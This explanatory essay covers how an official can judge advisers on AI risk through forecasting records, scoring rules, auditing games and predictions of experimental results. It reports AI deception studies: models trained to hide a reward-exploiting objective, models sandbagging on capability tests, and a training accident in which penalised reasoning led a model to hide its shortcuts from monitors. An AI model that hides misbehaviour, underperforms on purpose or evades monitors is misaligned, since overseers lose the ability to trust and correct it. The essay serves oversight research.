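Predictions need dates because memory is unreliable. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies political forecasting, found that many experts claimed to have given higher probabilities to events that happened than they had. If C gave a breakthrough a 20% chance but sincerely remembers saying 50%, C will seem to have half expected it. The official should therefore ask for the original document.

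Predictions also need to be specific enough that people who disagree about AI would agree on whether they came true. "AI will transform medicine" is too vague, so a forecaster might instead predict that "an AI system will score at least 90% on this exam by 31 December 2027." Professionals can get this wrong too. According to comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised the first report on its panel of AI experts because of an error involving a question that depended on what other people would later conclude.

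A record also has to be complete, because anyone can look good by showing only their correct forecasts. A reader's comment under Slate Star Codex's *The General Factor Of Correctness* describes a scam that works this way. A swindler phones 1,000 people and tells half of them that a share will rise and the other half that it will fall. He then phones only the 500 who heard the correct prediction and splits them the same way. After eight rounds, about four people have heard eight correct predictions and think he is infallible.

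A perfect forecasting record can arise by chance, without any cheating. If 1,000 commentators guessed at random on eight yes-or-no questions about AI, about four would get every answer right, and journalists would probably interview those four. An official should choose whose records to examine before finding out who was right, and should count every prediction each person made.

### Scoring the predictions

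The most common way to score probabilities is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting an event as 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not. Suppose B gave an 80% chance to an event that happened and a 30% chance to one that did not. B's score is

[(0.8 − 1)² + (0.3 − 0)²] ÷ 2 = (0.04 + 0.09) ÷ 2 = 0.065

If C gave 95% to the event that happened and 60% to the one that didn't, C's score is (0.0025 + 0.36) ÷ 2, or about 0.18. Lower is better, so C does worse overall despite being closer on the event that happened. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and somebody who always says 50% scores 0.25.

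The Brier score rewards honesty on every single question. If an expert believes that an event has probability q but reports p, the score the expert should expect is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The expert can make the (p − q)² part zero by reporting q, so exaggerating in either direction worsens the expected score. The q(1 − q) part depends only on the question. It is 0.25 for a fair coin toss but less than 0.05 for an event with a 5% chance, so a good forecaster who answers hard questions can score worse than a mediocre one who answers easy ones. The official should compare A, B and C on the same questions, or each of them with a simple rule such as "nothing will change".

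Forecasters can also score well easily by agreeing with prevailing opinion. *Slate Star Codex* suggests scoring people only where they departed from the expert consensus, adding points when they were right and subtracting points when they were wrong. An official could do this by scoring A, B and C only on questions where their answers clearly differed from those of most of their colleagues.

The Brier score, like a short list of seed questions, is a poor test of very small probabilities. If the true chance of an event is 1%, an adviser who says 0.1% can expect a score only 0.00008 worse than one who says 1%. The two would be practically tied in any tournament, although one puts the risk ten times as high as the other.

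### How many predictions it takes

Suppose that on yes-or-no questions A leans the right way 70% of the time and B 60% of the time. The official wants a test that would wrongly declare A better only 5% of the time if the two were equally good, and would detect the real difference 80% of the time. The standard formula for the number of questions each adviser must answer is

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.4) ÷ (0.7 − 0.6)²

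which comes to about 280. The values 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. At one scored prediction a month, A and B would need 23 years. With only 38 questions each, the official would detect the difference less than a quarter of the time, and B would get more answers right than A about 15% of the time.

Large differences are much easier to detect. About 25 questions per adviser would be enough to tell a 90% hit rate from a 60% one. Asking both advisers the same questions and scoring their probabilities, instead of just counting hits, also helps. But the formula assumes that the questions are independent, so policymakers would need more of them if they asked related questions about AI progress.

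Tournaments run by Metaculus, a forecasting platform, show how hard it is to rank good forecasters. *FutureEval Spring Results* (Metaculus, 2026) says the score differences across its 297 scored questions may be noise. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that, the following season, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question. If the teams were equally good, a gap at least that large would appear by chance 93.5% of the time. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had a statistically significant lead of 20 points. Policymakers can use a record of a few hundred questions to identify a clearly weaker forecaster, but not to rank two strong ones.

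### The largest test so far

Some people are better at forecasting than others. Tetlock and his colleagues asked a few thousand ordinary people to predict world events for a US intelligence research agency. As Slate Star Codex recounts, the same small group kept beating everyone else by more than luck could explain. They reportedly outperformed professional intelligence analysts, who had classified information, by as much as 30%. Such people are called **superforecasters**: generalists with a proven record of accurate short-term forecasts in tournaments.

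The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tested whether this skill helps in judging long-term dangers. From June to October 2022, it brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists in AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They answered 172 questions, some about the next few years and some about the rest of the century. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median specialist put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster at 1%. Few participants changed their minds, although the organisers paid them for persuading others.

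In September 2025 the institute published a study of the 38 questions that had answers by then. Superforecasters and specialists answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

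Both groups badly underestimated AI. The table shows the probabilities they gave to what actually happened, as the Forecasting Research Institute reported them.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Best AI score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best AI score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Best AI score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
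| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The specialists did better on AI because they expected faster change, but the same expectation made them less accurate on climate technology. The median specialist expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Specialists in both fields may simply have been optimistic about their own technology, and AI happened to advance quickly.

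Individual forecasters also failed to beat two rules that need no expertise, assuming that nothing would change and extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but there was no sign that even the median beat the trend rule. An adviser who scores well on questions like these may only be assuming that current conditions or trends will continue.

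### Does short-term accuracy reveal who is right about the long term?

The institute also compared each person's short-term accuracy with their estimates of long-term risk. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate participants were not consistently more or less worried than the least accurate.

In this tournament, the superforecasters did not have better records than the specialists, and better records did not go with lower estimates. Adviser A's supporters therefore cannot use accuracy to argue that the official should prefer the superforecasters' 1% to the specialists' 6%, and C's supporters cannot use it to argue for high estimates either.

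The result does not show that forecasting skill is irrelevant to judging long-term risk. With 169 people, the margin of error on a correlation near zero is about 0.15 either way, which rules out a strong link between the two measurements but not a weak one. The link between the underlying qualities could be stronger, because noisy measurements hide relationships:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the accuracy scores × reliability of the risk estimates)

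Suppose the accuracy scores have a reliability of 0.3, because luck matters a lot with only 38 questions, and the risk estimates have a reliability of 0.7. A true correlation of 0.3 would appear as about 0.14, which is too small to distinguish from zero in this sample.

The risk estimates may be even noisier than that. A comment under the institute's announcement cites a survey in which members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when asked for odds, such as "1 in 1,000", than when asked for percentages. An institute employee, replying in a personal capacity, thought the tournament's participants were probably less susceptible. But nobody had tested that, and an estimate that depends on the format of the question cannot correlate strongly with anything.

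The choice of questions also matters. Many of the 38 questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. Skill at recognising when things will stay the same may be of little use for assessing an unprecedented danger or judging whether one exists.

The specialists were also an unusual group. About 42% of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members consider AI a grave threat, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Another commenter noted that 51% of the specialists dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and suspected that those who remained were unusually open to unorthodox ideas. The 6% therefore should not be taken as the opinion of specialists in general, and the correlation missing in this group might exist among specialists in general.

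The organisers had hoped to find a faster way to judge forecasters than waiting until 2100. One candidate was how well people predicted the other participants' answers. Those who did this best gave lower estimates of every catastrophic risk, but predicting colleagues' answers is a different skill from forecasting catastrophes. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, had warned that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to this subject because feedback is slow and good stand-ins for long-term outcomes are hard to find. Forecasting Research Institute researchers later ran a smaller project to find near-term questions that bear more directly on the risk.

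The next large set of forecasts can't be checked until 2030, too late to help an official who has to decide about a release this year. In one of them, superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and specialists 9%, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say by then that artificial general intelligence exists.

### Surprises since 2025

More recent forecasts of AI progress show the same pattern. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it somewhat less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. The table combines some of Todd's comparisons with one from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). FrontierMath is a set of very difficult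 mathematics problems, and LiveCodeBench Pro is a programming test. The time horizon is the length of software task that an AI system completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert.

| Forecast | Who made it | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score of 32% by end of 2026 | Todd, who expected more than most | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 | Todd |
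| LiveCodeBench Pro score of 23% by end of 2026 | Todd, well above average | 53% by end of 2025 | Todd |
| Time horizon of 3.4 hours by end of 2026 | Median expert, April–May 2026 | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 | Forecasting Research Institute |
| OpenAI and Anthropic earning $90 billion a year by end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $100 billion a year by July 2026 | Todd |
| AI solves a major open mathematics problem in about 2054 | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024 | September 2026 | Todd |

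The mathematics forecast was the most mistaken. The researchers' question cited the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize, as an example of what AI would have to solve. Todd himself had given AI a 7% chance of doing this by the end of 2027. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that top forecasters still gave it only a 5% chance of happening in 2026 a few months before it did. It adds that AI systems now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but have also underestimated AI.

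These misses share a cause. Todd explains that in early 2025 he could not tell whether the previous year's faster progress would continue, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. The new trend continued, and his forecasts were too low on several tests. His list supports the conclusion that forecasters underestimated one trend, but it is weak evidence for ranking the forecasters. Forecasts about the wider economy were more accurate. Most people expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and there has been none.

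Scorers can also reach opposite conclusions about the same period by choosing different predictions and rules. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) collects what it calls the loudest public predictions about AI and marks each as a hit or a miss. By September only one of the five settled predictions had come true, and three of the four misses were claims by company leaders about 2025. Todd thinks readers would have done well to assume that whatever these leaders promised within six months would take six to 18. He would consider a prediction that comes true a year late fairly good, though the ledger marks it as a miss. Todd's way of counting is more useful if the official wants to know whether to prepare for a new ability.

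Good records have also failed to last. In a 2016 survey, 352 AI researchers predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones, and Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged in 2023 that they had got the pace about right. A commenter on *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* attributed this to luck. In a similar survey in 2022, researchers predicted that several milestones were about five years away, but ChatGPT reached them within months. They also placed at least one milestone about five years away that AI had already reached. Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, concluded that the language models of 2022 and 2023 surprised most experts.

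The results also depend on which group of forecasters the official consults. In the forecasts Epoch AI examined, the median prediction for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. Todd, on a different panel, expected a score of 32% a year later and was still more optimistic than most of that panel. An official who knew only the first result would think people forecast AI much better than an official who knew only the second.

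Todd made his forecasts for the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes its members as the prominent experts that policymakers would be most inclined to consult. The panel has over 330 of these experts and 60 superforecasters, according to the Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. In spring 2026, the members predicted a larger impact from AI by 2040 than they had nine months earlier, and the superforecasters had raised their predictions more than the experts had. The median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks reliably by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert expected. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters had expected slower progress than the experts.

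Much of what the panel predicts can't be scored for decades. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, on a survey from June and July 2026, includes forecasts of American life expectancy in 2100. Other forecasts can be scored sooner, and some concern harm rather than ability. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. If such an event occurs, both groups see a one in four chance that it will come by 2031. For the experts, this implies only about a 15% chance of an event by 2031, so after five years without one, even an adviser who considers it likely could point out that this had been the probable outcome.

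### When early success attracts followers

In *Track Records*, Huang used a computer simulation to show that a scientific community could fail to find its best members even if everybody could see a complete and correctly scored record for every expert.

In the simulation, each scientist repeatedly tosses the same biased coin and estimates how often it lands heads. They differ in how well they learn from their tosses. They predict the result of each toss, and everyone can see everyone else's average Brier score. In one version, scientists judge each other by these scores but form their beliefs from their own tosses alone. In the other, they also move their beliefs towards those of the colleagues with the best records.

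Following the best records made the community less accurate, and it made reputation a much worse guide to who was accurate. After a few coin tosses, the top scores belong mostly to lucky people. Others adopt their opinions, and soon everyone believes roughly the same thing. Longer records cannot undo this, because people with similar beliefs get nearly the same scores. If the coin lands heads 70% of the time, a scientist who believes 72% has an expected Brier score only 0.0004 worse than one who believes 70%.

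Accuracy improved greatly when the scientists ignored each other's records for the first 50 tosses. It improved less when half of them chose at random whom to listen to. Huang cautions that a simple simulation may not describe real science. Huang also discusses a similar model in which the community does come to rely on its best members, partly because its members learn more slowly whom to trust.

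The simulation is about scientists who influence each other. The official only listens, but A, B and C do influence each other, and they read the same celebrated forecasters. If one person becomes famous for a single correct prediction about language models and all three advisers move towards that person's views, their later predictions will succeed or fail together, and their records will look equally good. The official would learn more from predictions each adviser made before that person became famous, or from new ones each submits without seeing the others'.

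### Knowing what AI will do and knowing what makes it safe

Like a quiz on benchmarks, even a long, honest and independent record of predicting AI progress may measure the wrong skill. An engineer could predict the top speed of next year's aircraft very accurately without knowing whether a crack in the wing is dangerous. If this objection is right, the official should treat the advisers' records on AI progress as almost irrelevant to the release.

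Good judgment in one subject seems unlikely to carry over strongly to another. *Slate Star Codex* used a survey of readers of the forum LessWrong to look at whether people who are right about one controversy tend to be right about others. Better-calibrated readers were more likely to accept global warming, but the correlation was only 0.13, and the essay calls its measure of calibration very ad hoc. If skill carries over that weakly, even an excellent record in one subject would be little evidence of good judgment in another.

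The objection is right about skill, but advisers also base their safety arguments on what they expect AI to be able to do. In the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, the median expert put the chance that AI causes a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity by 2050 at 1% if progress up to 2030 is slow, and at 5% if it is rapid. Suppose adviser A accepts both figures and gives rapid progress a 20% chance and slow progress 80%. A's overall estimate is then 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 1%, or 1.8%. If A should have given rapid progress an 80% chance, the estimate should have been 4.2%, so A would have underestimated the danger by more than half without making any mistake about safety itself.

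Repeated surprise is therefore evidence against an adviser's understanding of AI, but the evidence is weaker if the surprises share a cause. In the 2022 tournament, the specialists gave each of the four AI outcomes between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the outcomes were independent, these ratios would multiply, and the evidence would favour the specialists' picture of AI progress by about 65 to 1. If all four came from one unexpected trend, it would favour that picture by only about 2.5 to 1. The right figure is probably nearer 2.5 to 1, and the outcomes surprised the specialists too.

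An official can also learn from how an adviser responds to a surprise. Todd identified two errors in his method, corrected them by the end of 2025, and says his forecasts then became more accurate. An official can ask A, B and C for the same kind of account, and for dated forecasts from before and after the change to check it against.

A wrong forecast should count only against claims that depend on the same judgment. If A says the system is safe because it cannot break out of its test environment, and A has underestimated AI's hacking skills three years running, the official has good reason to doubt that claim. If B had the same record, it would be only weak evidence against B's interpretation of a pattern inside the system. The official should also check C's record for false alarms. If C has repeatedly predicted disasters that did not happen, C is probably wrong about some part of how AI's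 abilities lead to harm, even if C foresaw every advance in those abilities.

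## Testing safety judgment on problems with known answers

To test whether an adviser can tell a safe system from a dangerous one, the official needs safety questions with known answers. These are scarce because developers rarely know for certain what is wrong with their own systems. Researchers can create some by planting flaws in models and seeing who finds them. They can also ask advisers to predict the results of unpublished experiments, or check old warnings against what happened.

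### Finding a planted flaw

Airports test their screeners by sending fake weapons through the scanners. An auditing game applies the same idea to AI. One team trains a model to misbehave in a particular way and to hide it, and other people then investigate the model without knowing the flaw. The first team knows the answer, so even an official with no technical training can check the verdicts.

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues ran a game of this kind that several later ones copied. Their model's objective was to get high scores by exploiting weaknesses in the grading, and they had trained it to conceal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective. But the game included no models without a hidden objective, so teams faced no penalty for unfounded suspicion, and Adviser C, who distrusts every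 current system, would have had an advantage.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at the UK's AI Security Institute, penalized false alarms. Three or four people trained five models, two of which were sandbagging, meaning they hid abilities during tests to look less dangerous than they were. The builders could also mislead the auditors by giving any model harmless odd habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives.

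The auditors, another three or four people, first practised on five simpler models. They then estimated the probability that each model in the test was sandbagging. To win, they had to give both sandbagging models a probability of at least 90% and every other model 50% or less. They also had to support each accusation with evidence that a referee found clear enough.

| Stage | What the auditors could do | Person-hours | Result |
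|---|---|---|---|
| Practice game | Question the models and read transcripts of their tests | 40 | Missed one of two sandbaggers |
| Final game, first phase | Also look for signs of deception inside the models | 160 | 1 of 5 models classified correctly |
| Final game, second phase | Also train the models further | 80 | 2 of 5 models classified correctly |

In the first phase of the final game, the auditors accused all three innocent models but only one of the two sandbaggers, so their accusations were worse than useless. Further training let them catch the other sandbagger, but accusing every model would also have caught both, for a score of two out of five.

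However, one game is weak evidence of anybody's skill. A person who tossed a coin for each model would get at most one right 19% of the time. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that ten models and one team of auditors are too few to estimate how often such audits succeed.

People cannot repeat a test once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI investigator, which could start afresh each time. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 flaws, such as inventing citations about AI safety or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The investigator made ten guesses about each model, and another AI model judged whether any was right. The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of attempts when it could only chat with the model, and in 58.0% with the best additional tool.

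So far, these games have not settled the dispute between A, who trusts behavioural tests, and B, who wants to examine a system's internal workings. In *AuditBench*, the three most successful tools all worked by questioning the model. One flaw was a habit of giving Anthropic's researchers nothing but praise. One questioning tool exposed it in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model, while none of the tools for looking inside the model helped. In the sandbagging game, questioning failed. Measurements inside the models correctly pointed to one sandbagger, but they also produced false alarms. The better method seems to depend on the flaw, which neither A nor B can know beforehand.

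An investigator can also have the right evidence and misread it. One model in *AuditBench* became increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation. The AI investigator read summaries that described this directly, but concluded that the model was trying to please the user. An official who judged advisers only by how much evidence they collected would miss this kind of mistake.

### Predicting the results of experiments

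Auditing takes weeks, but an adviser can predict the result of an experiment in minutes. To test an adviser this way, an official needs only a clear description of what the researchers did and a result the adviser has not seen.

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, gave this kind of test to 25 researchers who work on language models. Each question described two ideas with the same aim, such as two ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards, and asked which had performed better. The 45 questions covered five topics, with five researchers assigned to each topic. The majority was right on 22 of the 45 questions (48.9%), about what guessing would achieve. Counting only the best person on each topic gave 60%, but that overstates their skill because the same questions were used to determine who was best.

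The researchers agreed only a little more than they would have by chance. They sided with the majority of their group 75.1% of the time, while five people tossing coins would do so 69% of the time, because each person's own vote counts toward the majority. TASTE also found weak agreement between safety researchers, but it did not measure whether their judgments were correct.

The test may have been too small to detect some of the researchers' skill, since 45 questions give a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way. The researchers also spent only about nine minutes on each question. The official should also know that they often mistook the worse idea for the better one when it was more mathematical.

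An AI system that Wen's team had trained on 6,000 earlier comparisons got 29 of the 45 questions right (64.4%). It did about as well on ideas with unpublished results (63.6%). Ordinary AI models of the time did no better than guessing. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that small models trained on past outcomes matched or beat the leading general models. Practice with known results evidently improves this kind of judgment in AI, and it might do the same for people, whose predictions are rarely scored.

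The leading models have since become useful predictors without such training. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) asked five of them to predict how 269 changes to machine-learning programs would affect the results. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, correctly predicted whether a change would help or hurt 82% of the time. This figure cannot be compared with Wen's, because the models saw the code and judged changes to one program instead of choosing between rival methods. The study also did not test any people.

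Two of the findings should make the official cautious about prediction scores. First, a model's accuracy varied widely from task to task. GPT-6 Astra's predictions explained 81% of the variation in results on one task and 2% on another, although both were ordinary machine-learning problems. If people are as uneven, B could do very well on experiments about hidden objectives and badly on experiments about sandbagging. Second, all five models underestimated large effects. When a change had twice the typical effect, even the best model predicted only about 1.2 times the typical effect. An adviser who did the same would seem reliable on most questions but be wrong about the surprising results, which matter most for safety.

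Reading more may not make an adviser's forecasts much better. In *rTaste* (2026), six AI models proposed small experiments and forecast whether each would pass a threshold they had set. Searching the literature did not measurably improve their forecasts. The study had no human comparison, so it does not prove that an adviser's long bibliography is worthless. Asking how confident an adviser is may be more useful. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024), both the AI models and the human experts were right more often when they were more confident.

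Researchers also have to choose which experiments to run and work out what the results mean. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured these skills on eight research problems. It recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and at least two attempted each problem. The experts described their experiments in words, and the same AI programmer carried them out for everybody, so better programming skills could not raise a score. Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much computing time as the best human attempt to reach the same result, though the margin of error runs from barely any advantage to more than a fourfold one.

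An official could use the same arrangement to separate B's judgment from the skill of B's engineers. But Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose problems that give quick feedback and are easy to check, so a good score is much weaker evidence of conceptual judgment.

The official can also use the AI results as a baseline. If a widely available model predicts the outcomes of safety experiments as accurately as B does, B's predictions add little on questions of that type, even if B is highly distinguished. B might still be worth consulting on questions where neither people nor models have had any feedback.

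### The case of penalised reasoning

Old claims about safety can serve as seed questions once there is evidence to settle them. For example, many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of misbehaviour, such as a plan to cheat on a task. In March 2025, OpenAI researchers warned that penalising a model whenever such a plan appears could teach it to hide its misbehaviour instead of giving it up.

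Others soon expressed similar concerns. In July, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) called the chance to read a model's reasoning "fragile". Its many co-authors included Hubinger, Bengio and Jasmine Wang. (Korbak, Balesni and Wang are the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in 2026.) In October, *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) listed changes in training rewards among the things that could make reasoning unreadable.

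A year later, Google published the results of an accident. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, described a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts had mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. It was a small run and not part of any product. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the main figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

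| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Talk of shortcuts in the written reasoning | Down 61% |
| Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions | Up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

If the number of shortcuts rose in proportion to the signs of them, every 100 at the start became 126 by the end, and the number the model didn't mention rose from 11 to 46. Someone judging the model by its reasoning would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half, when it had grown by about a quarter. In a similar run without the mistake, the model's mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop.

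The researchers who gave the warning were right, but the official should be careful about how much credit to give them. They had said that penalties *could* hide misbehaviour, and a claim like that cannot turn out false. Suppose the official had instead asked the advisers in 2025 how likely it was that the share of unmentioned shortcuts would at least double if a developer penalised written reasoning in this way. If B had said 80% and A 30%, Google's result would multiply by about 2.7 the odds that B understands such training better than A. That is useful, but the official would need a few such answers before one adviser stood out.

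What the researchers already knew also matters. Someone who has seen an effect in one model and predicts it in another deserves less credit for foresight than someone who worked it out before seeing it, though the first person's warning may be more reliable. People also remember this warning partly because it came true. As with forecasts, the official should count every safety claim that A, B and C made, including reassurances, and have someone who does not know the outcomes draw up the list.

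Many of the claims will remain untested. A prediction about what would happen if a developer did something unwise can be scored only if a developer does it, and companies have little reason to publicise their mistakes. Checking past predictions is therefore slow and incomplete, but it uses real flaws and tests beliefs about why AI systems misbehave.

### How planted flaws differ from real ones

Nobody knows whether planted flaws are a fair substitute for real ones. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that theirs may be easier to find, because training a model to have one specific flaw changes a small part of it that researchers can often interpret, whereas a natural flaw might be spread more widely. Taylor and colleagues point out that planted flaws could also be harder to find, because their builders were trying to fool the auditors and a flaw that arises by accident might be less well hidden.

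How researchers plant a flaw in a model strongly affects how hard it is to find. In *AuditBench*, the AI investigator's average success rate was 51.3% on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest, although all types had the same 14 flaws. An adviser's score therefore depends heavily on the test builder's choices. Comparing advisers on the same models partly avoids this problem, but the adviser who is best at finding one type of flaw may not be best at finding another.

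Suppose B finds 70% of planted flaws and wrongly reports flaws in 20% of models that have none, and the official thinks there is a 5% chance that the new system has a serious flaw. If B audits the system and finds nothing, that chance falls to about 1.9%. But if B would find only 35% of natural flaws, it falls only to about 4.1%, so the audit provides almost no reassurance. A reported flaw loses less of its value as evidence, since it would raise the chance to about 16% in the first case and 8% in the second, and either could justify a delay.

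Applying the results to stronger systems is harder still. Both games relied mainly on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model Meta released in 2024 that is far weaker than today's best systems. Its planted flaws were habits that the researchers had trained into it, not part of a plan the model had made for itself. A more capable system might detect an audit and adapt to what the auditors tried. Skill at catching the weaker model might then be of little use, and C could reasonably say so even after coming last in the game.

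The official can partly test C's objection by using several generations of models. If the best auditors find 80% of the flaws in an old model, 60% in a newer one and 40% in the newest, C's pessimism about the next generation becomes more credible. A steady 80% would favour A and B. Neither result would rule out a sudden change in a system stronger than any in the test.

Companies could supply some natural flaws with known answers. Before October 2026, Google's accidental penalty would have made a good seed question because the flaw was real, Google had measured its effects, and outsiders had not heard of it. The official could ask every developer for such cases and promise to keep them confidential until the advisers had answered. Companies would probably hold back the most embarrassing ones, but even minor accidents would help test whether advisers who succeed with planted flaws also succeed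 with natural ones.

Repeating the tests will also make them less valid. Once contracts depend on auditing games, advisers will practise for them and learn the habits of the people who build the games. The official should therefore change the builders and the kinds of flaw each round.

### A test for advisers A, B and C

An official could commission the following test from a body that employs none of the advisers and sells nothing to the companies involved.

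1. The builders prepare 20 models, from at least three generations, and plant serious flaws in about half of them. They use several methods of planting and give some of the innocent models strange but harmless habits. A separate team confirms that each flaw is present. The advisers are not told how many models are flawed.
2. Each adviser leads a team of equal size, with the same computing budget and the same engineers to run experiments. For the first half of the time they can only question the models. For the second half they can also examine the models' internal workings.
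3. At the end of each half, each adviser gives a probability that each model has a serious flaw, and names the most likely one. The builders decide beforehand what counts as naming it correctly.
4. Each adviser also predicts the results of 40 unpublished safety experiments, including some natural accidents from companies, and gives a range for each. A current AI model answers the same questions.
5. The official publishes every score, including the false alarms.

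Auditors in the final sandbagging game had 48 person-hours per model. At that rate, a team of four would need about six weeks to audit 20 models. Someone guessing would classify at least 15 of the 20 correctly only about 2% of the time, while an adviser with about 80% accuracy would do so about 80% of the time. The test could therefore distinguish a good auditor from someone guessing, but it could not show which of two good auditors is better.

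Before the test begins, the advisers should predict its results, because their positions imply different ones:

| Adviser | Position | What the adviser should expect |
|---|---|---|
| A | Behavioural tests are enough | Questioning alone will expose nearly all the flaws, even in the newest models |
| B | Researchers must also examine internal workings | The second half will expose flaws that the first half missed, without many more false alarms |
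| C | No current method can show that such a system is safe | Every team will miss a large share of the flaws, and a larger share in newer models |

Each adviser should quantify these expectations, such as the share of flaws that each team will find in each generation of models. They should also write down how they would revise their estimates of 0.1%, 5% and 40% if the results contradicted their predictions. C might answer that no result on today's models could lower the 40%. That would be a legitimate position, but the official would know before paying for the test that it could not resolve the disagreement with C.

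A's 0.1% estimate is the most open to challenge. Suppose that, before any testing, there is a 5% chance that the new system has a flaw that would cause disaster. For a clean result to reduce that chance to 0.1%, A's methods would have to catch about 98% of such flaws, even if they never raised a false alarm. If A missed three of ten planted flaws, the official could be confident that A's methods catch fewer than 98%, at least of flaws like the planted ones. But if A found all ten, the official could be 95% confident only that A's methods catch more than about 74% of them. To show a 98% catch rate with the same confidence, A would have to find roughly 150 planted flaws without missing one.

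## Adversarial collaboration between people who disagree about AI risk

C could dismiss any result of such a test as irrelevant to stronger systems, and A could blame a poor score on the builders' choice of flaws. Both objections would be harder to make if C and A had helped design the test. An **adversarial collaboration** is a joint project in which people who disagree design a test, or find questions whose answers would change their minds. Daniel Kahneman, who studied expert intuition with Klein, began promoting the method in 2001 as a substitute for the usual exchange of critique, reply and rejoinder. His lecture *Adversarial Collaboration* defines it as "a good-faith effort to conduct debates by carrying out joint research".

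In an adversarial collaboration, the two sides agree on which evidence to use before they know whom it will favour, whereas in a debate each side picks its own evidence and tries to win over an audience. The two sides also don't have to end up agreeing, unlike in methods that seek a consensus, which encourage people to move towards the group's answer.

### The rules

The University of Pennsylvania's Adversarial Collaboration Project asks scholars to describe each other's positions fairly and then to design methods that both sides accept. With the rules Kahneman and others have added, the procedure has five steps:

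1. Each side states the other's view until the other side accepts the description.
2. The two sides agree on a test.
3. Before seeing any results, each side writes down what it would believe after each possible result.
4. A neutral arbiter runs the test if the two sides don't trust each other to do it.
5. They publish the results together, whoever they favour.

In an interview called *Adversarial Collaboration*, Kahneman said that friends can often manage without an arbiter. If they interpret the results differently, they can write them up "in two voices", but they have to be willing not to win.

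The third step matters most to an official, because a clever person can nearly always find a fault in a test after it goes against them. In *Daniel Kahneman, on Adversarial Collaboration*, Choe (2022) quotes Kahneman as saying "People don't change their minds", and that they believe their reasons because they already believe the conclusion. If he was right, refuting C's reasons for the 40% would only lead C to find new ones. A written commitment can't prevent that, but it lets other people see when C does it.

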